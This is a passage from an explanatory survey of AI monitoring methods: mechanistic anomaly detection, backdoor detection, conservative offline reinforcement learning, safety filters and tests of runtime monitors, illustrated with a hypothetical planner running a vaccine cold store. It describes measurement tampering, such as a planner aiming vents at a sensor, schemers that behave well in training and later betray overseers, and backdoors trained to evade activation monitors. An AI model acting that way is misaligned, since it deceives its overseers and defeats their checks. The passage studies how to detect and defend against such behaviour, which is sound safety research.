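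The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to distinguish the two ways of answering on hard questions with names they had not encountered. This table gives AUROC scores on four of the ten tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
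| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic, but no detector worked on every task with both models. Some of the failures are uninformative. On some other tasks, Llama never learned to answer differently for the two types of name, so there was nothing to detect. On the population task, nearly all the correct answers changed from "true" to "false" between the easy and hard questions, which is an extreme distribution shift. The sentiment task is a clearer failure, because the models had learned both ways of answering and the detectors still did badly.

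Trying many detectors would not have helped much either. Most of those based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, and some had correlations of 0.97 or more with each other. Detectors that estimated how parts of the network affected the answer were more independent, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

Among detectors trained only on trusted data, the best one for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.86 on questions where both ways of answering give the same answer, and 0.84 where they differ. This supports the idea behind the method, because the detector could detect the faulty rule even when it didn't lead to a wrong answer. However, the detector may have partly relied on the type of name. When Johnston and colleagues used only the names Alice and Bob, detection was easier on most tasks, probably because the detectors could use the name itself.

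### Comparing responses to small changes

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and observe which outputs change together. This newer method doesn't look at activations, which a model can learn to disguise. If a network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings, a change that weakens its wing detector will make it less sure about every ordinary picture of an aeroplane. But the change will hardly affect its confidence about a picture it calls an aeroplane only because of a checkerboard pattern in the corner.

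For a new input x with the model's answer ŷ, the basic score is

score(x) = averageᵢ Corr(ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)).

Here zᵢ is a trusted example with its correct answer, w is an altered version of the weights, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the altered model predicts the given answer. The correlation is computed across all the altered versions. A low score means the trusted examples do not explain the model's answer.

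Keenan and colleagues tested this on *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave in a way its normal training wouldn't produce. Backdoors are convenient because the researchers know exactly when the unusual mechanism is active. On image models, the method scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means a perfect defence. The best earlier method scored 0.83. These scores are optimistic because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave each detector its best score. The advantage shrank when the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training examples instead of 5%, with the new method scoring 0.63 and the earlier one 0.59.

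The results for language models, measured by AUROC, were stronger:

| Backdoor | Best detector based on activations | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A backdoor trained to disguise its activations | 0.91 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the training penalised activations that gave the backdoor away but not whatever the new method detects, so the perfect score doesn't rule out a model learning to evade this method too. The method also needs more computation than checking activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less. It also needs examples in which people trust both the answer and how the model arrived at it. The researchers report that detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained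 the trigger.

In another test, they gave an image model pictures of a kind it had not been trained on. These clustered separately from the ordinary pictures, as the pictures with a backdoor trigger did. The method can therefore detect an unfamiliar mechanism, but such a mechanism isn't always harmful.

### Faulty readings and changed processes

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) looks for unusual causes in the world instead of inside a model. It gives each quantity a true value and a measured value. In a *measurement anomaly*, the measured value is wrong but nothing else changes. A *mechanistic anomaly* here means a change in the real process, which changes the true value and can affect everything that depends on it.

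Suppose the air sensor in the cold store suddenly reads 12 °C, and a second thermometer sits in a vial of vaccine. If the vial stays at 5 °C for hours, the air sensor is probably faulty, but if the vial warms up, the air really is warm. A strange reading from the vial's thermometer can't be checked this way, because no other reading depends on the vaccine's temperature. Suhr and colleagues show that a sensor fault and a real change can be impossible to tell apart at the end of a causal chain, even with unlimited data.

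Two of the method's assumptions are risky when a planner runs the store. The method prefers explanations with few separate faults, but a planner could interfere with several sensors at once. It also assumes that measured values do not affect the system, but a planner may use the sensor reading to decide when to run the compressor.

They tried their program on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One measurement anomaly it reported was a 9.4-mile trip that took 12 seconds, which is clearly a recording error. Two of its three most confident mechanistic anomalies were fares of exactly $52. The program was right to flag these too, since the price did not depend on distance or time in the usual way. But nothing was wrong with the fares, because $52 was the flat rate for trips to or from JFK airport.

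### Harmless novelty

The main objection to checking reasons is that a harmless new event also has an unusual explanation, as the airport fare shows. ARC raises this problem itself. A diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a robber, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, a monitor that can distinguish tampering from a clever defence can probably also distinguish the defence from the cases in the trusted set. It would then flag the defence just as it flags tampering.

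A former member of ARC develops this objection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place, so it is safe, but not for the usual reason. He doubts that any definition could count this as normal and still count tampering as abnormal. His colleagues expected false alarms only in outlandish cases like this one, while he expected them whenever a robber used a slightly different drill. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful, since nobody has an algorithm to test.

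The cold store's planner might respond to its first power cut by asking a worker to pack ice around the vaccine. The monitor would return "unknown", although the vaccine is fine. The monitor is still conservative, because it hasn't silently passed anything, but it would block new solutions in emergencies, when the store most needs them. ARC replies that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people, and that in some applications it is enough to flag new situations for closer inspection.

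A broader definition of "the usual reason" would reduce the false alarms, but it could miss the cases that matter most. ARC also hopes to catch a *schemer*, an AI that behaves well in training only so that it can gain power later. According to the former member, a schemer that betrays its overseers is arguably acting for its usual reason, because it has always done whatever helped it gain power. ARC hopes the mechanisms would still differ, with the AI's answers depending on its beliefs about the world in training and on its strategy during a betrayal.

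### Tampering that stops halfway

ARC's most promising reply to the objection uses more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate as well as in front of a camera. If nobody tries to steal it, or a new defence protects it, both sensors look normal because the diamond is safe. A robber who tampers with both has to fool each one separately. The monitor could therefore accept any new event that makes both sensors look normal by keeping the diamond safe. ARC has mostly set this idea aside until it has a better account of explanations.

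A related proposal is to look at what would happen if only part of a plan were carried out. Half of an honest defence might let the robber take the diamond, but both sensors would then show that it was gone. Half of a tampering plan might fake the camera's reading but not the pressure plate's. The monitor could use the predictor to work out what the sensors would show for different parts of the plan, and treat any contradiction between them as a sign of tampering.

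Whether this works depends on the sensors. A diamond is either in the vault or not, so honest sensors should agree. Temperatures can differ within a room. Suppose the cold store has one sensor near the floor and another on the top shelf, and the planner can aim a separate vent at each:

| Steps carried out | Floor sensor | Shelf sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering plan: aim both vents | 5 °C | 5 °C |
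| Tampering plan: aim only the floor vent | 5 °C | 14 °C |
| Honest plan: run the compressor and fans | 5 °C | 5 °C |
| Honest plan: run only the fans | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Honest plan: run only the compressor | 5 °C | 14 °C |

The honest plan also produces a contradiction, because cold air settles near the floor when the fans are off. Roger and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their function dataset, where a program may pass some tests and fail others because of an innocent mistake. There may also be too few sensors. One reader of the online post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* argued that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do.

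In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the former member of ARC calls the proposal clever but raises four doubts about it. One is that nobody knows how to carry it out in a principled way, or why ARC's kind of explanation would help. He supports simpler experiments, such as deleting random parts of a plan or adding noise to an AI's activations to see whether signs of deception appear.

The number of possible partial plans is another difficulty. A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion subsets, and each extra step doubles that number. This worries him less, because an efficient search could probably find the revealing partial plans.

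He is also unsure what would happen if the AI hired people to tamper with the cameras or built another AI to do it. Leaving out part of the plan might mean that nobody gets hired, and the cameras would then correctly show an empty vault. A possible answer is to delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera", instead of parts of the plan. But the explanation of an honest defence also contains facts like "gravity is constant", and he doesn't know whether deleting that would make the picture contradictory.

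Finally, the robber may tamper as well. Suppose the AI protects the diamond and defends both cameras against him. Removing half of the AI's actions leaves one camera undefended, so the robber tampers with it and the cameras disagree. The monitor would then flag the AI for tampering when it was protecting the cameras. ARC acknowledges this problem and has no solution. Roger and colleagues also mention it.

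### Using a slow model as the standard

ARC often studies an easier problem, called *safe distillation*, that avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly. Suppose people trust a model T, but it answers slowly. They train a faster model U to give the same answers, and worry that U may be a schemer. In this setting, an anomaly is any case where U does something that T wouldn't. The monitor has to detect these cases about as quickly as U runs, so it can't run T each time.

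In the cold store, T could be a detailed simulation that takes all night to check a plan, and U could be a network that takes a second. Running T on a random 1% of plans would soon reveal if U often gave bad answers. But if U gave only one bad answer, when it mattered most, the check would have a 99% chance of missing it.

A fast monitor is possible in principle. U has learned to solve the same problems as T, so its internal calculations may contain enough information to predict T's answer even when U gives a different one. Finding this information is difficult. ARC's rough idea, as its former member understood it, was to match parts of U's reasoning with the parts of T's that do the same job.

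He is pessimistic about this, and gives chess as an example. T could be the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by working through every possible continuation of the game. This takes exponentially long. U could be a neural network that plays very well. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations with parts of an enormous search. The problem remains in more realistic cases, where U answers in a single pass through its network and T writes out a long chain of reasoning. If T can also search the web or consult people, why the two models agree depends partly on facts about the world, such as what a search usually finds. A monitor would have to learn those facts from examples, just as it would without T.

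## Making a planner respect the verdict "unknown"

A verdict of "unknown" affects a planner's behaviour only if it restricts the planner's actions or changes its score. Suppose the cold store's monitor messages the operators whenever it returns "unknown", but the planner's score depends only on the vaccine and the energy bill. If the planner's model predicts that turning the vents will save energy and keep the vaccine cold, the planner will turn them, because the message doesn't affect its score. It will even tend to choose plans that lead to unknown states, because its model has little data there and is most likely to overrate those plans.

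Much of the research on this problem concerns *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns how to act only from a fixed set of logs. The program can learn a model that predicts the result of each action, then search for the policy that scores best in the model. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, tried this on simulated robots that had to run or hop. With three of the four robots, the policy's performance in the simulator could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of search, which suggests the search was exploiting errors in the model.

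### Ending the plan in an unknown state

Kidambi and colleagues' solution, also called MOReL, searches in a deliberately pessimistic model. A detector first labels each combination of state and action "known" if the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are guaranteed to be within a distance α of the true ones, and "unknown" otherwise, even if the model happens to be accurate there. Every unknown combination then leads to an extra state, HALT, which the planner can never leave and where it loses κ points at every step.

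Suppose ordinary cooling earns 1 point an hour in the cold store, the learned model predicts 1.5 points an hour with the vents turned, and κ is 1. Over 24 hours, ordinary cooling scores 24 and turning the vents appears to score 36. In the pessimistic model, turning the vents leads to HALT, so that plan scores below −20 and the planner rejects it. HALT exists only in the planner's model, so the real equipment keeps running while the planner avoids plans that lead to unknown states.

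If κ is the largest loss that any real step could cause, HALT is at least as bad as whatever the unknown state really contains. A policy's score in the pessimistic model, J_p, then can't exceed its real score, J, by much:

J_p ≤ J + 2γRα/(1 − γ)².

Here R is the largest reward or loss in one step, and a reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ. The full result has another term for errors about the starting state. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, all scores lie between −100 and 100. An α of 1% allows an error of 198 points, which makes the guarantee useless, while an α of 0.01% allows an error of about 2. The model must therefore be extremely accurate wherever the detector outputs "known".

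In practice, nobody can measure how far a model is from the truth, so Kidambi and colleagues train four networks on the same logs from different random starting points. If the predictions of any two differ by more than a threshold, the combination counts as unknown. On the simulated robots, MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 tests, compared with 5 for the next best method, and the policy's score in the pessimistic model never rose far above its real score. But all four networks can make the same mistake. If the cold store's logs don't record the vents, all four will predict the same temperature whichever way the vents point.

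*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later method that also ends the plan at an unknown state, but awards zero from then on instead of a penalty. This deters the planner only if the predicted score for continuing is positive. If the score for the cold store consisted entirely of energy costs, zero would be the best score available, and maximising the score would favour plans that enter unknown states.

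### Charging for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed a softer penalty at the same time. Their method, MOPO, subtracts a multiple of the model's estimated uncertainty from each reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where r is the reward for action a in state s, u is the uncertainty about what the action will do, and λ is the penalty weight. Suppose plan A, which cools the whole store, promises 10 points with a total uncertainty of 0.5. Plan B, which turns the vents, promises 14 points with an uncertainty of 3.

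| Penalty weight λ | Plan A: 10 − 0.5λ | Plan B: 14 − 3λ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | B |
| 1 | 9.5 | 11 | B |
| 1.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 | Either |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | A |

Plan B's predicted score is 4 points higher than plan A's, but its uncertainty is 2.5 units greater, so the planner switches from B to A when λ exceeds 4/2.5 = 1.6.

The right weight depends on how much harm a unit of uncertainty can hide. If each unit can hide a loss of at most 2 points, a weight of 2 turns the penalised scores into guaranteed minimums, so plan A is really worth at least 9 points and plan B at least 8. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let η(π) be the true expected score of policy π, and ε(π) its total uncertainty in the model. If u never understates the model's error and λ is large enough, the policy π̂ that MOPO selects satisfies

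η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π)

for every other policy π. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underrate π by up to λε(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. Because the inequality also holds for the policy that produced the logs, where uncertainty should be low, MOPO should do about as well as that policy or better.

The proof needs a measure of uncertainty that never understates the error, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has no such guarantee. They train several networks that each predict a range of outcomes, use the largest predicted standard deviation as the measure, and choose λ by hand. This measure includes ordinary randomness as well as uncertainty caused by limited data. If workers open the cold store's door at random, the temperature will be hard to predict however long the logs are. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents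 the same penalty as the generic form, but describes u as the disagreement between models, which is meant to measure only the uncertainty caused by limited data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the penalty to real robots and combines it with a training algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small.

Yu and colleagues think a penalty may have an advantage over HALT, because it lets a planner take a few risky actions and then return to familiar conditions. However, a large enough predicted reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. A plan with a predicted reward of 30 points and an uncertainty of 3 scores 24 at a penalty weight of 2, which easily beats plan A. MOReL would reject that plan however high its predicted reward, as long as the detector classified it as unknown and κ was large enough. Neither method helps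 if the uncertainty estimate is wrong. If the networks all make the same error and give plan B an uncertainty of only 0.5, it beats plan A at every penalty weight.

### Lowering the scores that search favours

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) changes the predicted score itself. It addresses design problems, such as finding a protein or a robot's shape, where a program has a list of past designs with measured scores and must propose a better one. The usual approach is to train a network to predict the score, then adjust a design in small steps that each raise the prediction. This often produces a design that the network badly overrates.

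Their method searches for such designs during training:

1. Take designs from the list, and adjust each one for 50 steps to raise the current network's prediction.
2. Train the network to fit the measured scores, while lowering its predictions for the adjusted designs and raising them for the listed ones.
3. Repeat these steps until training ends. Then start from the best listed design, adjust it for 50 steps, and propose the result.

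In symbols, the second step minimises

½·E_D[(f(x) − y)²] + α(E_μ[f(x)] − E_D[f(x)]),

where f(x) is the predicted score of design x, y is its measured score, E_D is the average over the listed designs and E_μ is the average over the adjusted ones. (This α is a weight, unrelated to MOReL's α.) If the weight is too small, the network still overrates bad designs. If it is too large, the search never leaves the list. Trabucco and colleagues therefore let the program choose α to satisfy a limit on how far the average prediction for adjusted designs may exceed the average for listed ones. After they rescaled the scores, one limit worked for all the tasks with continuous designs, and another for all those with discrete designs.

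The limit applies to an average, so a single bad design can still get a high prediction if the others get low ones. The protection also depends on how the planner searches. Trabucco and colleagues use the same number of steps in training and in the final search so that the search stays where training has lowered the predictions. They report that changing the number of steps made little difference, but a planner that searches differently might reach designs that training never covered. In their experiments, the method gave the best result on four of seven tasks and outperformed the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall.

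### How many alarms a learner needs

A planner can respect "unknown" only if a learner reports it at the right times. Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a framework for such learners in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). For each question, the learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". When it answers "I don't know", it then sees the correct answer. The aim is to limit how often this happens. They designed the framework for cases where a learner's exploration affects the examples it sees.

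*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies what happens if the learner may also make a few mistakes. Suppose the builders of the cold store have 1,000 hypotheses about which settings keep the vaccine cold, and exactly one is right. Each time the learner observes an answer, it discards the hypotheses that predicted something else.

| Mistakes allowed | Rule for answering | Most "don't know" answers |
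|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answer only if all remaining hypotheses agree | 999 |
| 1 | Until the first mistake, follow the majority if at most 31 hypotheses disagree with it. After that, answer only if all agree | 61 |
| 9 | Always follow the majority | 0 |

If no mistakes are allowed, a "don't know" may eliminate only one hypothesis. If one mistake is allowed, the learner can answer "don't know" at most 31 times before making it, because each of those answers eliminates at least 32 hypotheses. At most 31 hypotheses remain after the mistake, and they can lead to at most 30 more "don't know" answers. If nine mistakes are allowed, the learner never has to answer "don't know", because every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses.

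These limits hold even if a planner chooses the questions, since they don't depend on which questions are common. But the planner may choose the question on which the learner makes its one mistake, and that mistake could be a silent pass. The limits hold only if the right hypothesis is on the list.

### Halt, fall back, ask or investigate

Penalties keep a planner away from unknown states, but the store can still end up in one, for example because a part breaks. The builders then need a response that works in the real world:

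| Response | In the cold store | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Switch the equipment off | The vaccine warms up |
| Fall back | Return the vents to normal and use a simple thermostat | The fallback may fail too, for example if the vents are stuck |
| Ask a person | Call a technician | Help may be slow or expensive |
| Gather information | Move the vents for ten minutes and compare the readings | The test may be harmful or inconclusive |

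Halting is safe only if doing nothing is safe. In the earlier model of the store, vaccine at 5 °C reaches 9 °C after an hour in air at 25 °C, so switching off the cooling could spoil it before a technician arrives.

**Falling back**

A *latent safety filter* hands control of a robot to a second controller, trained for safety, when the robot's next planned action seems too unsafe. A world model compresses images from the robot's camera into a short list of numbers, the latent state. Another network estimates how safe the robot will remain if it takes the planned action and then acts as safely as it can. The filter intervenes if this estimate is below a threshold.

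The estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, which makes a fixed threshold unreliable. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore adjust the threshold as the robot moves. Their filter compares each estimate with a revised one based on the next image, and becomes more cautious if the first was too optimistic. It sets the margin by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses past errors. They tested the filter on a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, in runs of 1,000 steps:

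| Controller | Goals reached | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.92 | 287 |
| Fixed threshold | 1.16 | 140 |
| Adjusted threshold, 40% target error rate | 1.32 | 44 |
| Adjusted threshold, 10% target error rate | 0.80 | 20 |

The adjusted threshold led to far fewer unsafe steps than the fixed one. But the test counted steps that the learned network rated as unsafe, not collisions, so it would miss any danger that the network missed. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft" because it limits only the long-run share of steps on which the estimate is wrong by more than the margin. They also don't assume that the second controller is truly safe. They point out that one latent state may correspond to several real states, and that the estimate is not necessarily the worst value among them. The filter can therefore pass a latent state that is a mixed cell.

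**Asking a person**

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst case among the models it considers plausible, and can defer to a human mentor. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it avoids causing unprecedented events with probability as close to 1 as its designers choose. The designers must limit the complexity of the events this covers, but they don't have to define which events are bad. The agent also does at least as well as its mentor. In the cold store, it would avoid aiming the vents at the sensor if nobody had ever done so, even if its designers had never thought of the vents.

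The guarantee cannot be applied directly yet, because the paper offers a practical algorithm only for very simple sets of models. It also covers only unprecedented events, so it would not prevent a failure that had already happened once. Like mechanistic anomaly detection, the method may also block a harmless new solution.

**Gathering information**

Suppose plan A always scores 10 points. Plan B has a 70% chance of scoring 14 points and a 30% chance of spoiling the vaccine and losing 50, so it averages −5.2 points if the planner doesn't check it first. If the planner could test beforehand whether B was safe, it would use B if it was and A otherwise, averaging 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 10 = 12.8 points. A perfect test is therefore worth up to 2.8 points compared with always choosing A, so the planner should run a ten-minute test that deducts 1 point but not call out a worker if that deducts 5.

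Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, argue that an agent sometimes has to run such tests because watching passively can't resolve its uncertainty. A robot that drifts off course may be wrong about its position or have a loose wheel, and it needs to know one to work out the other. In one setting with a simulated walking robot, hiding some of the sensors reduced performance by 19%, and changing how the robot responded to commands reduced it by 27%. Both changes together reduced it by 77%, well above the sum of 46%. Such a large interaction was unusual. Only about 13% of the 120 configurations had a combined loss that exceeded the sum by more than 5% of normal performance.

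Banerjee and Goan propose an agent that would measure how strongly the two uncertainties are linked. When the link was strong, it would tighten its safety limits and switch from its task to diagnostic movements. They have tested the measure but not the diagnostic behaviour. The networks behind the measure stay fixed after training, so they couldn't learn from the results of the diagnostic movements.

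A monitor could also use data collected during deployment to track where its abstraction is reliable. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an agent keep certificates of how accurate each part of its learned model is, and update them as it collects data. In the paper's example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. A verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the robot had better evidence. The paper presents this as a research agenda and reports no experiments.

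A poor abstraction can prevent the agent from collecting that evidence. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, consider an agent that chooses between abstractions by how well each predicts its own simplified states. They prove that the agent can settle on an abstraction that merges states with different best actions. This abstraction predicts its own states well, and the data the agent then collects never reveal the mistake. They recommend judging all candidate abstractions by the same measure of value.

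### Whether caution costs too much

Critics say these methods are too cautious to be useful. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often can't match an expert even when its logs include the expert's actions. Yu and colleagues' own results include an example, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. With a one-legged hopping robot and logs that came partly from an expert, MOPO scored 24. It scored 56 without the penalty, and copying the logged actions scored 112.

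But the penalty lowered the average score in only this one of the 12 tests. It raised the average in the other 11, although several of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. MOReL scored 109 in the hopping test, so caution doesn't always prevent a planner from matching an expert. MOReL averaged 64 over the 12 tests, compared with 37 for MOPO.

A penalised planner can also score much higher than the best run in its logs. Yu and colleagues took logs of a two-legged robot running and used them to plan for a new goal, jumping while running. The best logged run scored 1,809 under the new goal, planning without a penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017. MOPO could depart from the logged behaviour because its penalty depended on the model's estimated error, not simply on whether an action was new.

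A cautious planner may do poorly because its logs are not varied enough. With a four-legged robot, MOReL scored 3,663 when its logs came from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 when they came from random movements. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from logs can avoid a loss of this kind. The builders would need more varied data, because a less cautious planner would rely on guesses.

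The evidence on safety filters is less favourable. In Huriot and colleagues' test with the car, every filter reduced the number of goals the car reached from about six to about one. In an easier test with only two obstacles, the car reached all its goals with or without a filter. Under normal conditions, the adjusted threshold reduced unsafe steps from 1.2 per run to none and increased use of the safe controller from 10 to 22 of about 600 steps. Huriot and colleagues criticise an earlier filter, UNISafe, for treating unfamiliar regions as failures, which can keep a robot out of safe places.

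### Why a good average is not enough

An *optimistic* learner does the opposite of MOReL. It assumes that an action it has never tried earns the highest possible reward, so it tries the action and lowers its estimate if the result is disappointing. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this works reasonably well even when the learner sees the world only through an abstraction. They measure its *regret*, the total difference between the expected score of the best policy and that of the learner's policies. With high probability, the regret over K episodes of H steps each is at most

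O(εK) + Õ(H√(XAT)),

where X is the number of cells, A is the number of actions, T = HK is the total number of steps, and O and Õ leave out constants and, for Õ, logarithms. (The simple form holds once T is large enough.) The second term is the cost of learning, which becomes negligible per episode as K grows. The first is the cost of the abstraction, which adds at most a fixed amount to each episode, in proportion to

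ε = H·η_R + ½H²·η_P.

Here η_R is the largest difference in reward between two states in the same cell. For η_P, take two states in the same cell and add up the absolute differences in their probabilities of leading to each cell; η_P is the largest such sum. The learner doesn't need ε as an input. In the worst case, no learner that uses the same abstraction can avoid this kind of loss.

Suppose an episode in the cold store is a night of 24 hourly steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point. If the states in each cell differ in reward by at most 0.01 and lead to the same cells with the same probabilities, ε is 0.24 points out of a possible 24. But if one cell contains both states where the vaccine is good, worth 1 point an hour, and states where it is spoiled, worth nothing, ε is at least 24. The bound then allows the learner to lose all 24 points every night, so it gives no protection against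 the mixed cells that matter most to a monitor.

Even a small regret bound permits a rare disaster, because regret adds up expected losses. A policy that loses all 24 points on one night in a thousand has the same average loss as one that loses 0.024 points every night and never spoils a batch. The optimistic learner is especially likely to cause the disaster, because it may have to spoil vaccine to learn that turning the vents is a bad idea. One spoiled batch hardly affects the average over thousands of nights.

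MOReL and MOPO have the same limitation, because their guarantees also concern expected scores. A larger penalty for spoiled vaccine makes the planner try harder to avoid it, but a plan with a high average score can still occasionally spoil a batch. To prevent this, the builders need a separate, strict limit on the probability of a loss. Even a 0.1% chance of spoiling the vaccine each night gives a 31% chance of losing at least one batch in a year, if the nights are independent.

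## Testing the monitor under distribution shift

A planner that respects "unknown" is only as safe as the monitor that returns it. The builders can't use the original logs to test how the monitor will behave in new conditions, because they used those logs to make it. They have to create new conditions deliberately and find another way to determine whether each state is acceptable.

### The test procedure

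The builders can test a monitor in three steps:

1. Set aside normal data that played no part in building the monitor. Choose the alarm threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms on it.
2. Freeze the threshold. If the builders adjust it after seeing the shifted cases, the results will only show how well the monitor does when someone knows which shift is coming.
3. Try three kinds of shift, and count the errors for each kind separately. An *appearance-only shift* makes the readings unusual while the state stays acceptable. A *value-only shift* makes the state unacceptable while the readings stay normal. A *combined shift* does both.

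In the cold store, the builders should set aside whole weeks for testing instead of random hours. Neighbouring hours have almost the same readings, so a monitor built from one hour will nearly always pass a test on the next.

This table applies the test to the box monitor that passes 0.8 to 1.5 kW and 3 to 7 °C. The sensor reads 5 °C in every row:

| Shift | Test | Compressor | Vaccine | Verdict | Result |
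|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance-only | Hottest day on record | 1.7 kW | 5 °C | Unknown | False alarm |
| Value-only | Door left open | 1.2 kW | 12 °C | Pass | Silent pass |
| Combined | Vents aimed at the sensor | 0.3 kW | 14 °C | Unknown | Correct |

If the builders had left out the open door, they would have concluded that the monitor detects every bad state and is just a little too cautious.

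Tests most often leave out value-only shifts because they are hard to make. Researchers usually add noise to normal images or borrow images from another dataset, and both methods tend to change the appearance. To make a value-only shift, the builders have to know which differences the monitor ignores and measure the outcome independently. The datasets with tampered measurements do include such shifts, since their fake positives look good on every measurement. In the cold store, the builders could start from their list of mixed cells. They could fill the shelves with vials of water, put thermometers in some of the vials, then open the door or stop the fans.

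### Three questions for a monitor

Monitors differ in what they try to detect, so a fair test has to take their purpose into account. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues sort monitors by the question they answer:

| Question | Name of the monitor | Example in the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input within the intended operating conditions? | Operational design domain (ODD) | Check that the outside temperature is below the limit the equipment was designed for |
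| Is the input like the training data? | Out-of-distribution (OOD) | Check that the power and temperature readings resemble the logs |
| Will the model fail on this input? | Out-of-model-scope (OMS) | Check for signs that the model's temperature forecast is wrong |

A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, or fail on a familiar one well within the operating conditions.

Dario and colleagues classify monitors that read a network's internal activations as OMS monitors, because unusual activations may come from an unusual input or from the network misreading an ordinary one. Many researchers call these OOD monitors. Under Dario and colleagues' definition, a box monitor on a network's activations addresses the third question, and one on the cold store's raw readings addresses the second.

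### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the network as wrong on 20.2% of the test images, because it missed the runway, drew a box that overlapped the true one too little, or reported a runway that wasn't there.

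The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the limits for a normal landing, such as a distance of at most three nautical miles. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the image is) and number of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor drew boxes around the network's activations for correct detections.

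The researchers used three metrics, each a share of all the images. *Safety gain* is the share where the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the image. *Residual hazard* is the share where the network is wrong and the monitor accepts it. *Availability cost* is the share where the network is right and the monitor rejects the image anyway. The last column follows from the other three:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
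|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors rejected almost half of the network's errors, but they also rejected 41% of all the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2%. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted. Only the OMS monitor did clearly better than chance on its own, rejecting nearly twice as many errors as random rejection at the same rate would have.

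Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since the same would be true of three random monitors. The researchers also say that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems. The ODD monitor has a different justification, however, because a landing system may have to refuse an image from outside its approved conditions even if the network is right about it.

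In a second experiment, they corrupted the same images with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness, at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position didn't change, so the ODD monitor couldn't detect any of this. Three of the 15 corruptions resemble the three kinds of shift:

| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD monitor: residual hazard | OOD monitor: availability cost | OMS monitor: residual hazard | OMS monitor: availability cost |
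|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
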